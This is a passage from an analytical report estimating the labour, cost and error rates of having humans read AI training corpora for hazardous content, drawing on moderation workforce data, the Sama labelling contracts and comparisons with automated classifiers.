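| Reading speed | 238 words a minute | 300 to 175 | 13,900 to 23,800 |
| Hours per reviewer a year | 1,500 | 1,740 to 1,080 | 15,100 to 24,400 |
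| Readings per document | 1 | 1 to 3 | 17,500 to 52,500 |
| Size of corpus | 500 billion tokens | 500 billion to 13.7 trillion | 17,500 to 480,000 |

Reading the example corpus would take about 12,000 to 100,000 reviewer-years, depending on reading speed, working hours and the number of readings per document. Corpus size affects the total more than these three factors combined. A developer who wants people to read everything would save far more labour by training on less text than by hiring faster readers.

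### Current corpora

Reflection's figures also show how much depends on when the reviewers start. They could read the English web text at any of several stages, and each stage of automated cleaning leaves them less to do:

| Text to read | Tokens | Reviewer-years for one reading |
|---|---|---|
| English web text without exact copies | 111 trillion | 3.9 million |
| After deleting near-copies | 53 trillion | 1.9 million |
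| After simple quality rules | 19.5 trillion | 680,000 |
| After quality classifiers | 9.7 trillion | 340,000 |
| Finished mixture, including code, PDFs and other languages | 13.7 trillion | 480,000 |

Reviewers who started before this cleaning would spend more than 3.5 million reviewer-years on copies and low-quality pages that the developer would discard anyway, so even a developer committed to human review would want software to do most of the deleting first. The estimate for the finished mixture is rougher than the others because it is based on the reading speed of English prose, even for source code and text in other languages.

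OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-6 Astra, and reading them once would take more than 350,000 reviewer-years. Training on the same text repeatedly does not increase these totals, since a reviewer only has to read each document once.

### The existing workforce

The best public information on moderators comes from reports required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report on their moderation teams, including their language skills, at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. They published their first reports in a standard format in February 2026.

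The headcounts in these reports can be misleading. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. A moderator who works in several languages may be counted under each, so adding up the counts for each language can overstate the total. X reported more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. Facebook and Instagram share Meta's moderators, some of whom also handle content from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining their role.

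TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, according to the trade publication Social Media Today (2026). With YouTube's 6,024, that makes about 9,800 people. If they all left their current work, they could read the example corpus once in about 1.8 years, or spend 30 seconds on each document and finish in under three months. The whole industry is larger, since this count covers only two platforms and, for TikTok, only one region. The industry therefore has enough people to read a small research corpus once.

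The same 9,800 people would need 54 years to read a frontier corpus of 15 trillion tokens once, or seven years to spend 30 seconds on each document. A workforce ten times as large would still need more than five years for one full reading, and nobody in it would be free to moderate the platforms during that time.

Social media companies don't attempt exhaustive human review of their own content either. Twitter's users posted about 375 million public tweets, including retweets, on the day in September 2022 that Tonneau and colleagues studied. That is nearly as many as there are documents in the example corpus. The study's standard for careful review was three people per tweet, each judging 100 tweets an hour. Reviewing every tweet from that day to this standard would take about 1.4 million moderators working eight hours each, and the work would have to be repeated for the next day's tweets.

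A corpus is easier in this respect, because it stops growing once the developer has collected it. Reviewers can spread one reading over months, and the developer can add people to finish sooner. The moderation industry relies on software to choose what human reviewers see, but that alone does not prove that a developer of a small model must do the same.

### Fewer moderators every year

The moderation workforce is shrinking, at least at companies that publish figures or whose plans have reached the press. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, up slightly from 6,287 at the end of 2023 (Euronews, 2024). By December 2024 it had 5,807, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. The latest figure, 3,738, is 41% lower than in early 2024, though 64 higher than in the second half of 2025.

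TikTok's EU moderators could have read the example corpus once in about 2.8 years at their 2024 staffing level. The current, smaller team would take 4.7 years. TikTok has gained users while the team has shrunk, and software now does most of the removals. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported in March 2026 that Meta, too, would soon cut back its use of outside moderation firms. Meta has paid such firms, including Accenture, to supply people who review posts.

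By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta plans for AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. The first job losses will likely be at contractors whose agreements Meta doesn't renew. Meta says the change improves quality, but some employees think the company is moving too fast.

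These cuts don't change how many people a full reading would take, and they could help a developer in the short term by leaving experienced moderators available for other work. But a developer repeating the review for every new model would need a permanent workforce, and the industry that trains and manages such people is shrinking.

### Meeting a deadline

Developers can't always wait a year or two for a finished corpus. To finish one full reading in three months, a developer would need four times as many people as the number of reviewer-years:

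| | People needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|
| Example corpus, 30 seconds a document | 9,100 |
| Example corpus, full reading | 70,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens, 30 seconds a document | 273,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens, full reading | 2.1 million |

A slower review needs fewer reviewers at once, but the text gets older while they work. If the review takes two years, the newest web page in the corpus is at least two years old when training starts. The developer could keep adding recent pages, but reviewers would have to read those too.

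Developers also rebuild their corpora for new models. Reviewers could keep their verdicts on unchanged documents and read only the new or changed ones. If these made up a fifth of a 15-trillion-token corpus, reading them would take about 105,000 reviewer-years, more than ten times what the combined TikTok and YouTube workforce described above could do in a year.

Reviewers' decisions are useful only while the rules stay the same. If a developer discovers halfway through the review that it should also exclude a laboratory technique nobody had thought dangerous, reviewers would have to reread every document they had cleared, or at least every one that might mention the technique. O'Brien and colleagues' automated pipeline could reprocess the example corpus in about a day and a half. A developer is likely to revise its rules more than once, so this difference matters even for a corpus small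 enough for people to read.

### Languages without reviewers

A total headcount is also a poor guide for a corpus in many languages, because reviewers can only judge text they understand. In early 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also covered Serbian. It had none dedicated to Maltese or Irish, Euronews reported, though the company said it could cover at least one official language of every EU country. At the English reading speed, six people could read about 140,000 documents of average length in a year.

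Larger languages can also have very few moderators for the amount of text. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English for the same amount of content on YouTube, and only 7.5% as many on X.

According to a summary of *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, X had similar numbers of moderators for Italian and Bulgarian, although its users posted 78 times as much in Italian. X had no moderators for the national languages of about 16 million of its users in the EU. The study used platform reports from 2023 and 2024, and estimated the amount of content from one day of tweets and a sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos.

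The number of reviewers a language needs also depends on how well software can find harmful text in that language. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators reviewing the tweets that a classifier considered most likely to be hateful, giving priority to those with more engagement. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result, partly because there were more tweets and partly because the classifier was less accurate. Tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained practically unmoderated with the staff that X reported.

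A developer therefore couldn't expect an existing moderation team's languages to match the corpus. It would have to recruit for each language separately, and the shortage of reviewers would be worst in the languages where platforms have invested least. Moderators without an assigned language, like the 6,024 at YouTube, may be useful for judging pictures or video, but a text corpus needs people who can read it. If some of these moderators can't read English well enough, the estimate of 1.8 years for the example corpus is too low.

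## Where reviewers would come from and what they would cost

A developer that needed 17,500 reviewer-years of reading probably wouldn't employ the reviewers itself. Technology companies buy much of their moderation and annotation from outsourcing firms, which recruit workers in low-wage countries. This arrangement affects how much of the developer's money reaches the reviewers, how fast they have to work, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

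### The supply chain

An AI developer or social media platform decides what needs labelling, writes the rules and hires an outsourcing firm such as Sama, Teleperformance or Telus. The firm may do the work in its own offices or pass it to a local subcontractor.

Some clients instead use online labour platforms, such as Appen and Clickworker, which divide the work into small tasks. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers find tasks this way, as independent "work providers" without an employer. Software manages workers on these platforms, whereas outsourcing firms have human supervisors.

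Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, identified 17 outsourcing firms whose work reaches 43 of Africa's 55 countries. The firms' clients are mainly in North America and Europe. The industry is hard for outsiders to trace because firms change their names, and some give moderators the title "customer service representative".

The outsourcing firm usually sets quotas, because it has to deliver what the client has paid for. One team manager told Pidoux and colleagues that he had to make his staff complete 50 tasks a day. Pay often depends on such targets. *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025), based on the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's interviews with about 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries, found that bonuses can make up a quarter of a moderator's total pay. Some moderators lost their jobs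 for missing targets. In corpus review, such targets would reward skimming, and a developer might never notice the harmful documents that a hurried reviewer let through.

Both the client and the annotation firm check quality. For *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of company statements about modern slavery, researchers wrote the labelling instructions and a firm tested them on a small sample. The researchers revised the instructions when they saw patterns of errors, and random checks continued throughout the project. The firm received at least $18 per hour of annotation. That price excludes the time the researchers spent writing and revising the instructions, which a developer would also have to pay for.

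It is less clear who is responsible for the workers. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) argues that outsourcing lets technology companies impose strict standards on the work without managing the workers or setting their wages. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) describes the same pattern in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela. Several disputes in Kenya now concern whether a client can avoid liability by outsourcing.

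### Sama's work for OpenAI

The closest precedent for paid corpus review is a project in which Kenyan workers labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Perrigo (2023) described the project in the TIME magazine article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers.

OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a detector for violent, hateful and sexual text. The detector would check ChatGPT's output and could also help remove toxic text from later training data. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers labelled them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

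OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and agreed to pay $12.50 an hour. The most junior workers, who made up most of the teams, took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, including a bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit material. Quality analysts, who checked the labels, could take home up to $2 an hour. Workers therefore received between 11% and 16% of the hourly price.

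Sama gave a higher pay range of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, or 12% to 30% of the $12.50 price. It said the price also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. So the difference between price and pay was not all profit, and any developer that set up its own review team would face many of the same costs.

Workers and management also disagreed about the quota. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. The quota has a large effect on the price of each passage, and so on what the example corpus would cost if each document took as long as a passage:

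| Passages per shift | Minutes per passage | Price per passage | Price for the example corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (workers' upper figure) | 2.2 | $0.45 | $184 million |
| 150 (workers' lower figure) | 3.6 | $0.75 | $307 million |
| 70 (Sama's figure) | 7.7 | $1.61 | $659 million |

The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, so the comparison is approximate, but the workers' lower figure is close to the 3.84 minutes per document assumed in the earlier calculations. Sama's figure suggests that careful labelling takes twice as long as reading alone.

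The project ended in March 2022, eight months early, and the two companies and the workers gave different reasons. In February, Sama had started a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. Sama said it cancelled all its work for OpenAI because OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the pilot began. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and that there had been a miscommunication.

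Four employees remembered their managers giving another explanation, which was that Sama was ending the work because of TIME's 14 February investigation into its moderation of Facebook. Three days after the investigation was published, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the firm would wind down its work for OpenAI. Perrigo writes that the work was also ended because it was traumatic. Most of the workers moved to projects without the bonus for explicit material, and others lost their jobs.

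At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours, enough to read about 250,000 average documents, or 0.06% of the example corpus. Even this small project ran into trouble over pay, illegal material and publicity within months. A developer that depended on one contractor for a full review could lose all its reviewers partway through the corpus.

### Pay and job security in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence suggests pay has stayed low. Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 current and former data workers, nearly all content moderators and most in Kenya. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 72% reported earning $500 a month or less, compared with average earnings in Kenya of $590. The survey isn't representative, because a moderators' union distributed it and most respondents no longer had jobs. In Ghana, TBIJ found that moderators working on Meta's platforms through a contractor had a base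 wage of £65 a month. Meta told TBIJ that it requires its contractors to pay fairly.

*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* cites research showing that most data workers are educated well beyond what their tasks require. A developer could therefore find capable readers at these low wages, though keeping them is harder.

Many contracts are too short for a long review. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 24% of those who answered had contracts of less than three months, and another 11% had no contract at all. Contracts of six to twelve months were the most common. Some workers had their contracts renewed three or more times, so a reviewer on a short contract may still stay for a long time. But when a reviewer leaves, the developer loses what they learned about difficult cases and has to pay to train someone else.

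Clients can also end the work suddenly. *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (Capital FM, 2026) reports that Sama announced the layoffs in April, after Meta ended a large contract. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November that Sama was closing down and selling its assets. Sama's work is the closest precedent for corpus review, but the firm will no longer be available to do it.

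Developers can also move contracts for commercial reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI began phasing out the last of its work with the labelling company Scale AI days after Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale, though OpenAI was already reducing its use of the company. A developer sending its whole corpus to an outside firm would have to consider that a competitor might buy a stake in it.

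Kenyan moderators formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, as Mathenge recounts in *Data Workers Organizing*. In one lawsuit, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, just under $30 million, from Meta and Sama, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. The claim is more than seven times the $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook that Sama gave up in 2023.

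The disputes have also drawn in campaigners and other former workers. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, wants compensation for workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. More than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for their conditions, according to *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa). *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya) reports that a Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements.

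If these efforts succeed, $12.50 an hour will be too low an estimate for future work. Clients can respond by moving the work to another country. TBIJ reports that Meta moved its African moderation from Kenya to Ghana after moderators sued, and that conditions in Ghana were worse. The threat of moving helps keep prices low, but each move requires recruiting and training a new team.

Pay and support vary within the industry. Moderators employed directly in Britain and the United States generally have better access to psychological support than those who work for contractors. In Turkey, people moderating TikTok for Telus told TBIJ that they had to use their breaks to see the company psychologist, although Telus says such breaks are unlimited. TikTok moderators at Teleperformance in Colombia called their support inadequate, and one described having to work "like a computer". Better support would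 cost more, because each session requires paying both the counsellor and the reviewer.

European moderation jobs are disappearing as well. TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that some of those dismissed are fighting back. In Dublin, TikTok plans to cut 300 jobs, mostly in safety, and a contractor that does moderation and AI training is cutting 720, according to RMIT. These workers have relevant experience, but a developer hiring them in Europe would have to pay European wages.

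### Specialists

Ordinary moderators can recognise many kinds of hateful or sexual text, but judging dual-use science takes specialist knowledge. A reviewer needs to know what is already widely available, which steps are difficult, and what someone could do once they had a missing detail. A virologist may be no better than a layperson at judging a page about nuclear materials, so a developer would need specialists in several fields.

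Suitable reviewers are much scarcer than science graduates. Many already work in laboratories, hospitals or government, so a developer would have to compete for their time. It would also have to vet them, since anyone who can recognise a dangerous method may be able to use it. Collecting thousands of documents describing such methods for review would create another security risk, because the collection would be useful to an attacker.

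The WMDP data and tests are a rough indication of what this expertise costs. They cost more than $200,000, about as much as OpenAI's three contracts with Sama were worth, and covered only a few dangerous subjects.

Language models are now a cheaper source of specialist labels. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) tested having models refine the instructions for labelling biomedical text, which typically cost between a few cents and a few dollars per dataset. It concludes that models could be a highly cost-effective alternative to human labour, but that specialists still produce the best annotations. A developer trying to remove the last few dangerous documents may therefore still find specialists worth paying for.

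### The cost of one reading

The cost of a full reading is the number of hours multiplied by the hourly price. One reading of the example corpus takes about 26.2 million hours, so at the Sama contract price it costs:

26.2 million × $12.50 ≈ $330 million

That is about 80 cents per document. It is also about 84 times the value of Sama's moderation contract with Facebook.

A second price, $18 an hour, allows for better conditions. It uses average earnings in Kenya, $590 a month, as a rough proxy for a living wage. At that rate, a reviewer earns $7,080 a year, or $4.72 for each of 1,500 productive hours. If costs other than take-home pay stay at the level in the Sama contract, about $11 an hour, the total is just under $16. The $18 price leaves about $2 an hour, or more than $3,000 per reviewer a year, for additional counselling and supervision. The minimum price paid for *AIMS.au* was also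 $18 an hour.

For specialists, $100 an hour is an assumption. It is what an employer pays if a scientist costs $150,000 a year, including overheads, and does 1,500 hours of productive review. The table shows the cost at all three prices, and the cost of looking at each document for only 30 seconds:

| Price per hour | Example corpus, full reading | Example corpus, 30 seconds a document | 15 trillion tokens, full reading |
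|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 (Sama contract) | $330 million | $43 million | $10 billion |
| $18 (average Kenyan earnings, more support) | $470 million | $61 million | $14 billion |
| $100 (specialist) | $2.6 billion | $340 million | $79 billion |

Raising reviewers' pay from about $1.40 an hour to $4.72 and improving their support would add only 44% to the bill, because take-home pay is a small part of the contract price. A developer that could afford the cheapest version could probably afford to pay and support its reviewers much better.

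These totals may still be too low because they assume that the developer pays only for productive hours. If it takes 2,000 paid hours to get 1,500 productive ones, the cheapest option for reading the example corpus would cost about $440 million. Having three people judge every document, as Tonneau and colleagues did with tweets, would triple the cost.

Ordinary reviewers could screen out recipes, football reports and other documents that specialists don't need to read. If they passed on 1 document in 100, specialists would need about 262,000 hours for the example corpus, at a cost of $26 million. This is much more realistic than having specialists read everything, and it adds only 8% to the cost of the cheapest full reading. But it works only if ordinary reviewers can tell which documents to pass on, and the most dangerous ones may look like any other scientific paper.

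### The cost of automation

O'Brien and colleagues' automated pipeline took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems for supervising language models, uses a rental price of $2.39 an hour per H100. At that price, the run would cost about $6,900. The cheapest human reading would cost nearly 48,000 times as much.

Part of this difference is because the classifier processes only the documents the blocklist flags. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the pipeline, including researchers' salaries and expert labels. Even if those cost $1 million, human review would be more than 300 times as expensive, and the developer could reuse the pipeline.

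A fairer comparison is with a language model that reads every document. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) calls a model "low-cost" if it costs no more than $0.15 per million input tokens. At that price, reading the example corpus of 500 billion tokens would cost $75,000, and reading 15 trillion tokens would cost about $2.3 million. Instructions and answers would add to this, but the total would still be far less than the cost of human reading.

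Direct comparisons of people and models show a smaller gap. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), by Levi, Levi and colleagues at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content, compared professional reviewers with six AI models on the same 1,500 short videos. The people cost $974 and the models between $25 and $459. The people scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best models scored 0.91, and one of them cost $28, about 1/35 as much as the people.

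That result slightly favors the people, because the company's own senior reviewer decided which of their labels were correct. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. More than half the videos were risky, whereas harmful documents in a corpus are rare. The price gap is smaller than for text because running a model on video is expensive, while a person can watch a one-minute clip faster than they can read a 915-word page.

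Two other studies give prices for automated moderation of short text. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025) measured the cost of checking 1,000-byte messages (roughly 340 tokens) with several language models. The most expensive model cost more than 100 times as much as the cheapest. *BELLS-O* timed small models built for moderation and found that processing many prompts at once, instead of one at a time, cut the cost by a factor of 59 to 158.

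The table puts these results on the same scale. The *BELLS-O* row is calculated from processing times and the study's rental price of $1.50 an hour for an older processor.

| What is checked | Checked by | Cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Average corpus document | People, at $12.50 an hour | $800 |
| Average corpus document | Low-cost language model, at $0.15 per million tokens | $0.18 |
| Average corpus document | Pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues | $0.02 |
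| Video of up to one minute | People, in Levi and colleagues | $650 |
| Video of up to one minute | AI models, in Levi and colleagues | $17 to $306 |
| Message of 1,000 bytes | Language models, in *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* | $0.03 to $4.45 |
| Short prompt | Small moderation models, in *BELLS-O* | $0.001 to $0.01 |

Labelling data for other kinds of training has become similarly cheap. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) had language models write conversations and judge which of two answers was better. Each finished pair cost 1 to 2 cents, including the writing.

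### Could frontier developers afford it?

Some developers could afford human review. TBIJ reports that Meta made a net profit of $62 billion in 2024. The $10 billion needed to read 15 trillion tokens at the Sama price is about one sixth of that. Three readings would cost nearly half the profit, and a full reading by specialists would cost more than all of it. But a small company or university group couldn't afford even the $330 million for the example corpus.

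Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated that paying people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, even at low wages. They argue that developers should compensate the people whose writing they use. On that view, a large bill for human work on a corpus is not absurd in itself. But their argument is about what developers owe writers, and it doesn't show that paying people to review the data would make a model safer.

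Human review would also be far more expensive than training. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens. By a standard estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or 9 × 10²⁵ operations in total. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, renting enough of them at $2.39 an hour each costs about $150 million. Having people read the corpus once would cost about 65 times as much. The ratio would be lower for a larger model, which would cost more to train but no more to review.

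Money alone wouldn't be enough to recruit the reviewers, either. Reading 15 trillion tokens would take 525,000 reviewer-years, and a developer trying to hire that many people quickly would drive up wages. The Sama price is for a project with three dozen workers, so it may be a poor guide to the cost of a workforce thousands of times larger.

The stronger objection is that paying for human review would add little to what software already does. If 1 document in 1,000 is harmful, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist would miss about 8,200 harmful documents in the example corpus. Even if human reviewers caught all of them, the $330 million full reading would cost the developer about $40,000 for each additional harmful document removed.

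Perfect reviewers would also save the about 34 million harmless documents that the blocklist discards. Counting only that benefit, the developer would pay nearly $10 for each document saved. That might be worthwhile for a rare scientific paper, but not for an ordinary web page. Both costs assume perfect reviewers and would be higher for real ones.

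## How often reviewers are wrong

The cost estimates above assume that reviewers make no mistakes, but real reviewers miss some harmful documents and remove some harmless ones. Even with careful reviewers, most of the removed text would be text that the developer wants to keep.

### The arithmetic of rare documents

Suppose a reviewer has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 5%. Under the working assumptions, the example corpus has about 410,000 harmful documents and 409.5 million harmless ones. One full reading would then have these results:

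- Harmful documents missed: 410,000 × 0.05 ≈ 20,500
- Harmless documents removed: 409.5 million × 0.05 ≈ 20.5 million
- Precision: 389,000 ÷ (389,000 + 20.5 million) ≈ 2%

About 53 of every 54 documents the reviewer removed would be harmless. For half the removals to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.1%.

Precision is much higher for common targets. If 3% of documents were toxic, roughly the share that *Towards Safer Pretraining* found in large web datasets, the same reviewer would have a precision of 37%. Some kinds of social media content are about as rare as the working assumptions imply. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of forbidden nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08%, and of violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%.

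The developer would wrongly remove 5% of its corpus, which it could probably do without. But using this reviewer instead of O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist would let through about 12,300 more harmful documents and cost at least $330 million for the reading, though it would also keep about 14 million more harmless documents.

### Three readers for each document

A developer could have three people read each document and remove it if at least two of them flag it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of the three miss a harmful document is:

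3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That is 0.7%, or about 3,000 documents in the example corpus. The same formula gives the false positive rate. The developer could also choose a different rule for combining the three verdicts:

| Rule for removal | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader flags it (single reading) | 20,500 | 20.5 million | 2% |
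| Any of three readers flags it | 50 | 58 million | 0.7% |
| At least two of three flag it | 3,000 | 3.0 million | 12% |
| All three flag it | 58,000 | 51,000 | 87% |

The majority rule reduces both kinds of mistake by about 85%, but it triples the cost to nearly $1 billion. Sending a document to a third reader only when the first two disagree gives the same result for little more than the cost of two readings.

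It is optimistic to assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, because reviewers with the same training and instructions tend to make the same ones. If none of them knows much virology, a second or third reading will not help with a dangerous virology paper. Suppose that each reader misses 5% of harmful documents, including 2% that look harmless to everyone, and that the rest of their misses are independent. The majority would then miss about 9,300 documents, three times as many as if all misses were independent. Even with a hundred readers per document, the total could not fall below 8,200.

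All three readers may also mistake a harmless document, such as a safety data sheet full of chemical hazards, for a dangerous one. The developer would gain more from choosing readers with different backgrounds than from hiring more readers with similar ones.

### What platforms publish about mistakes

Moderators make more decisions about harmful content than any other group, but there is little public data on how often they are wrong. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the EU's Digital Services Act requires "indicators of accuracy" only for automated moderation. In 2019, a group of experts that Facebook had commissioned to assess its public reports asked the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated judgements. Facebook's parent company, Meta, released its first global precision figures in December 2025, but they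 don't separate human decisions from automated ones, and Meta has not published a matching figure for recall.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about 1 removal in 10 was a mistake. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale reports that this came to more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months. By the end of June 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct.

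A precision of 90% is far higher than the 2% calculated above, but the tasks are different. Meta's moderators mostly see posts that software or users have already flagged, so a much larger share of what they judge breaks the rules. The average also depends on the mix of violations. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Spam can dominate the average, so it is a poor measure of how well anyone judges harder material.

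Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of removed posts. Two people may judge the same post, with a third to break a tie. Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that these people also make mistakes. Their mistakes can substantially affect Meta's estimates. In late 2025, its estimate of the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples.

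If that explanation accounts for the whole increase, and the new labels are right, the old procedure missed about a third of the violations in the samples, even though its reviewers' job was to measure the problem. The new procedure might instead be too strict. Telling which is true would require gold labels from another source.

The accuracy figures that platforms report under the Digital Services Act concern software, but they show how misleading such figures can be. Trujillo and colleagues collected them for the second half of 2025:

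| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported accuracy that rounded to 100% for software that caught only about half the violations. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and when violations are rare, nearly all decisions concern harmless posts. A person who approved every document in the example corpus without reading it would be 99.9% accurate. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough for a developer to judge whether a review team is good.

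The recall figures also need caution. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok's software handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, which is the same number as TikTok's recall. If the two are the same measurement, TikTok has counted only the violations that somebody eventually found, and its true recall is lower.

TikTok's accuracy figures also seem to depend on the definition. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. TikTok reported 91.8% for the next six months, using the EU's new standard format. Its moderation is unlikely to have worsened enough in that time to explain a tenfold rise in the error rate.

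### Why appeals don't measure error

Figures on reversed decisions are easier to find than error rates, but they can make moderation look far worse than it is. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

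Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when the centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up. It disagreed with 70% of decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech.

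The centre decided another 7,378 cases in the user's favour without seeing the content, because the platform had not supplied it. Including these cases would raise the share of overturned decisions to 88%, but they do not show that the platform misjudged anything.

Even the 59% is not an error rate, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 20,000 of the removals are mistakes, an error rate of 2%. If users appeal half of the mistaken removals and 2.5% of the correct ones, the platform receives 34,500 appeals. It should reverse 10,000 of them, or 29%. That reversal rate is close to the EU figure, but it is about fifteen times the error rate.

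In a 2008 test of legal document review, volunteers, mostly law students, judged 13,339 documents. The test was part of TREC, a series of research competitions in finding text, supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The competing teams appealed 966 of the judgements to a senior authority. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) reports that about 80% of the appeals succeeded, so about 6% of all the judgements were overturned. The true error rate was probably higher, since the teams had no reason to appeal mistakes that helped them and couldn't appeal mistakes they didn't notice.

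Appeals are more useful for noticing changes. Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was removing more harmless posts.

Corpus reviewers would not have even this signal. Nobody tells the owner of a web page that a developer has left the page out of a corpus, so nobody appeals. To find its reviewers' mistakes, a developer would have to pay other people to check a random sample of documents, including those the reviewers approved.

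### Lawyers and scientists

Legal document review is much closer to corpus review than moderation is. In American lawsuits and government investigations, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to a request. Lawyers have traditionally found these documents by reading the whole collection. Most of the collection is irrelevant, and missing a relevant document can lead to court penalties.

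Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot studied one of the largest such reviews. When the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI, the US Department of Justice asked for documents about the deal. For about four months, 225 lawyers worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, to review 1.6 million items. The review cost $13.6 million, or $8.50 per document, more than ten times the 80 cents per corpus document estimated above at the Sama price.

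About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers independently judged a random sample of 5,000 of the same documents. The original lawyers had marked 488 of these as relevant. Team A marked only 238 of the 488, and Team B only 263. Each team also marked about a thousand documents that the original lawyers had considered irrelevant.

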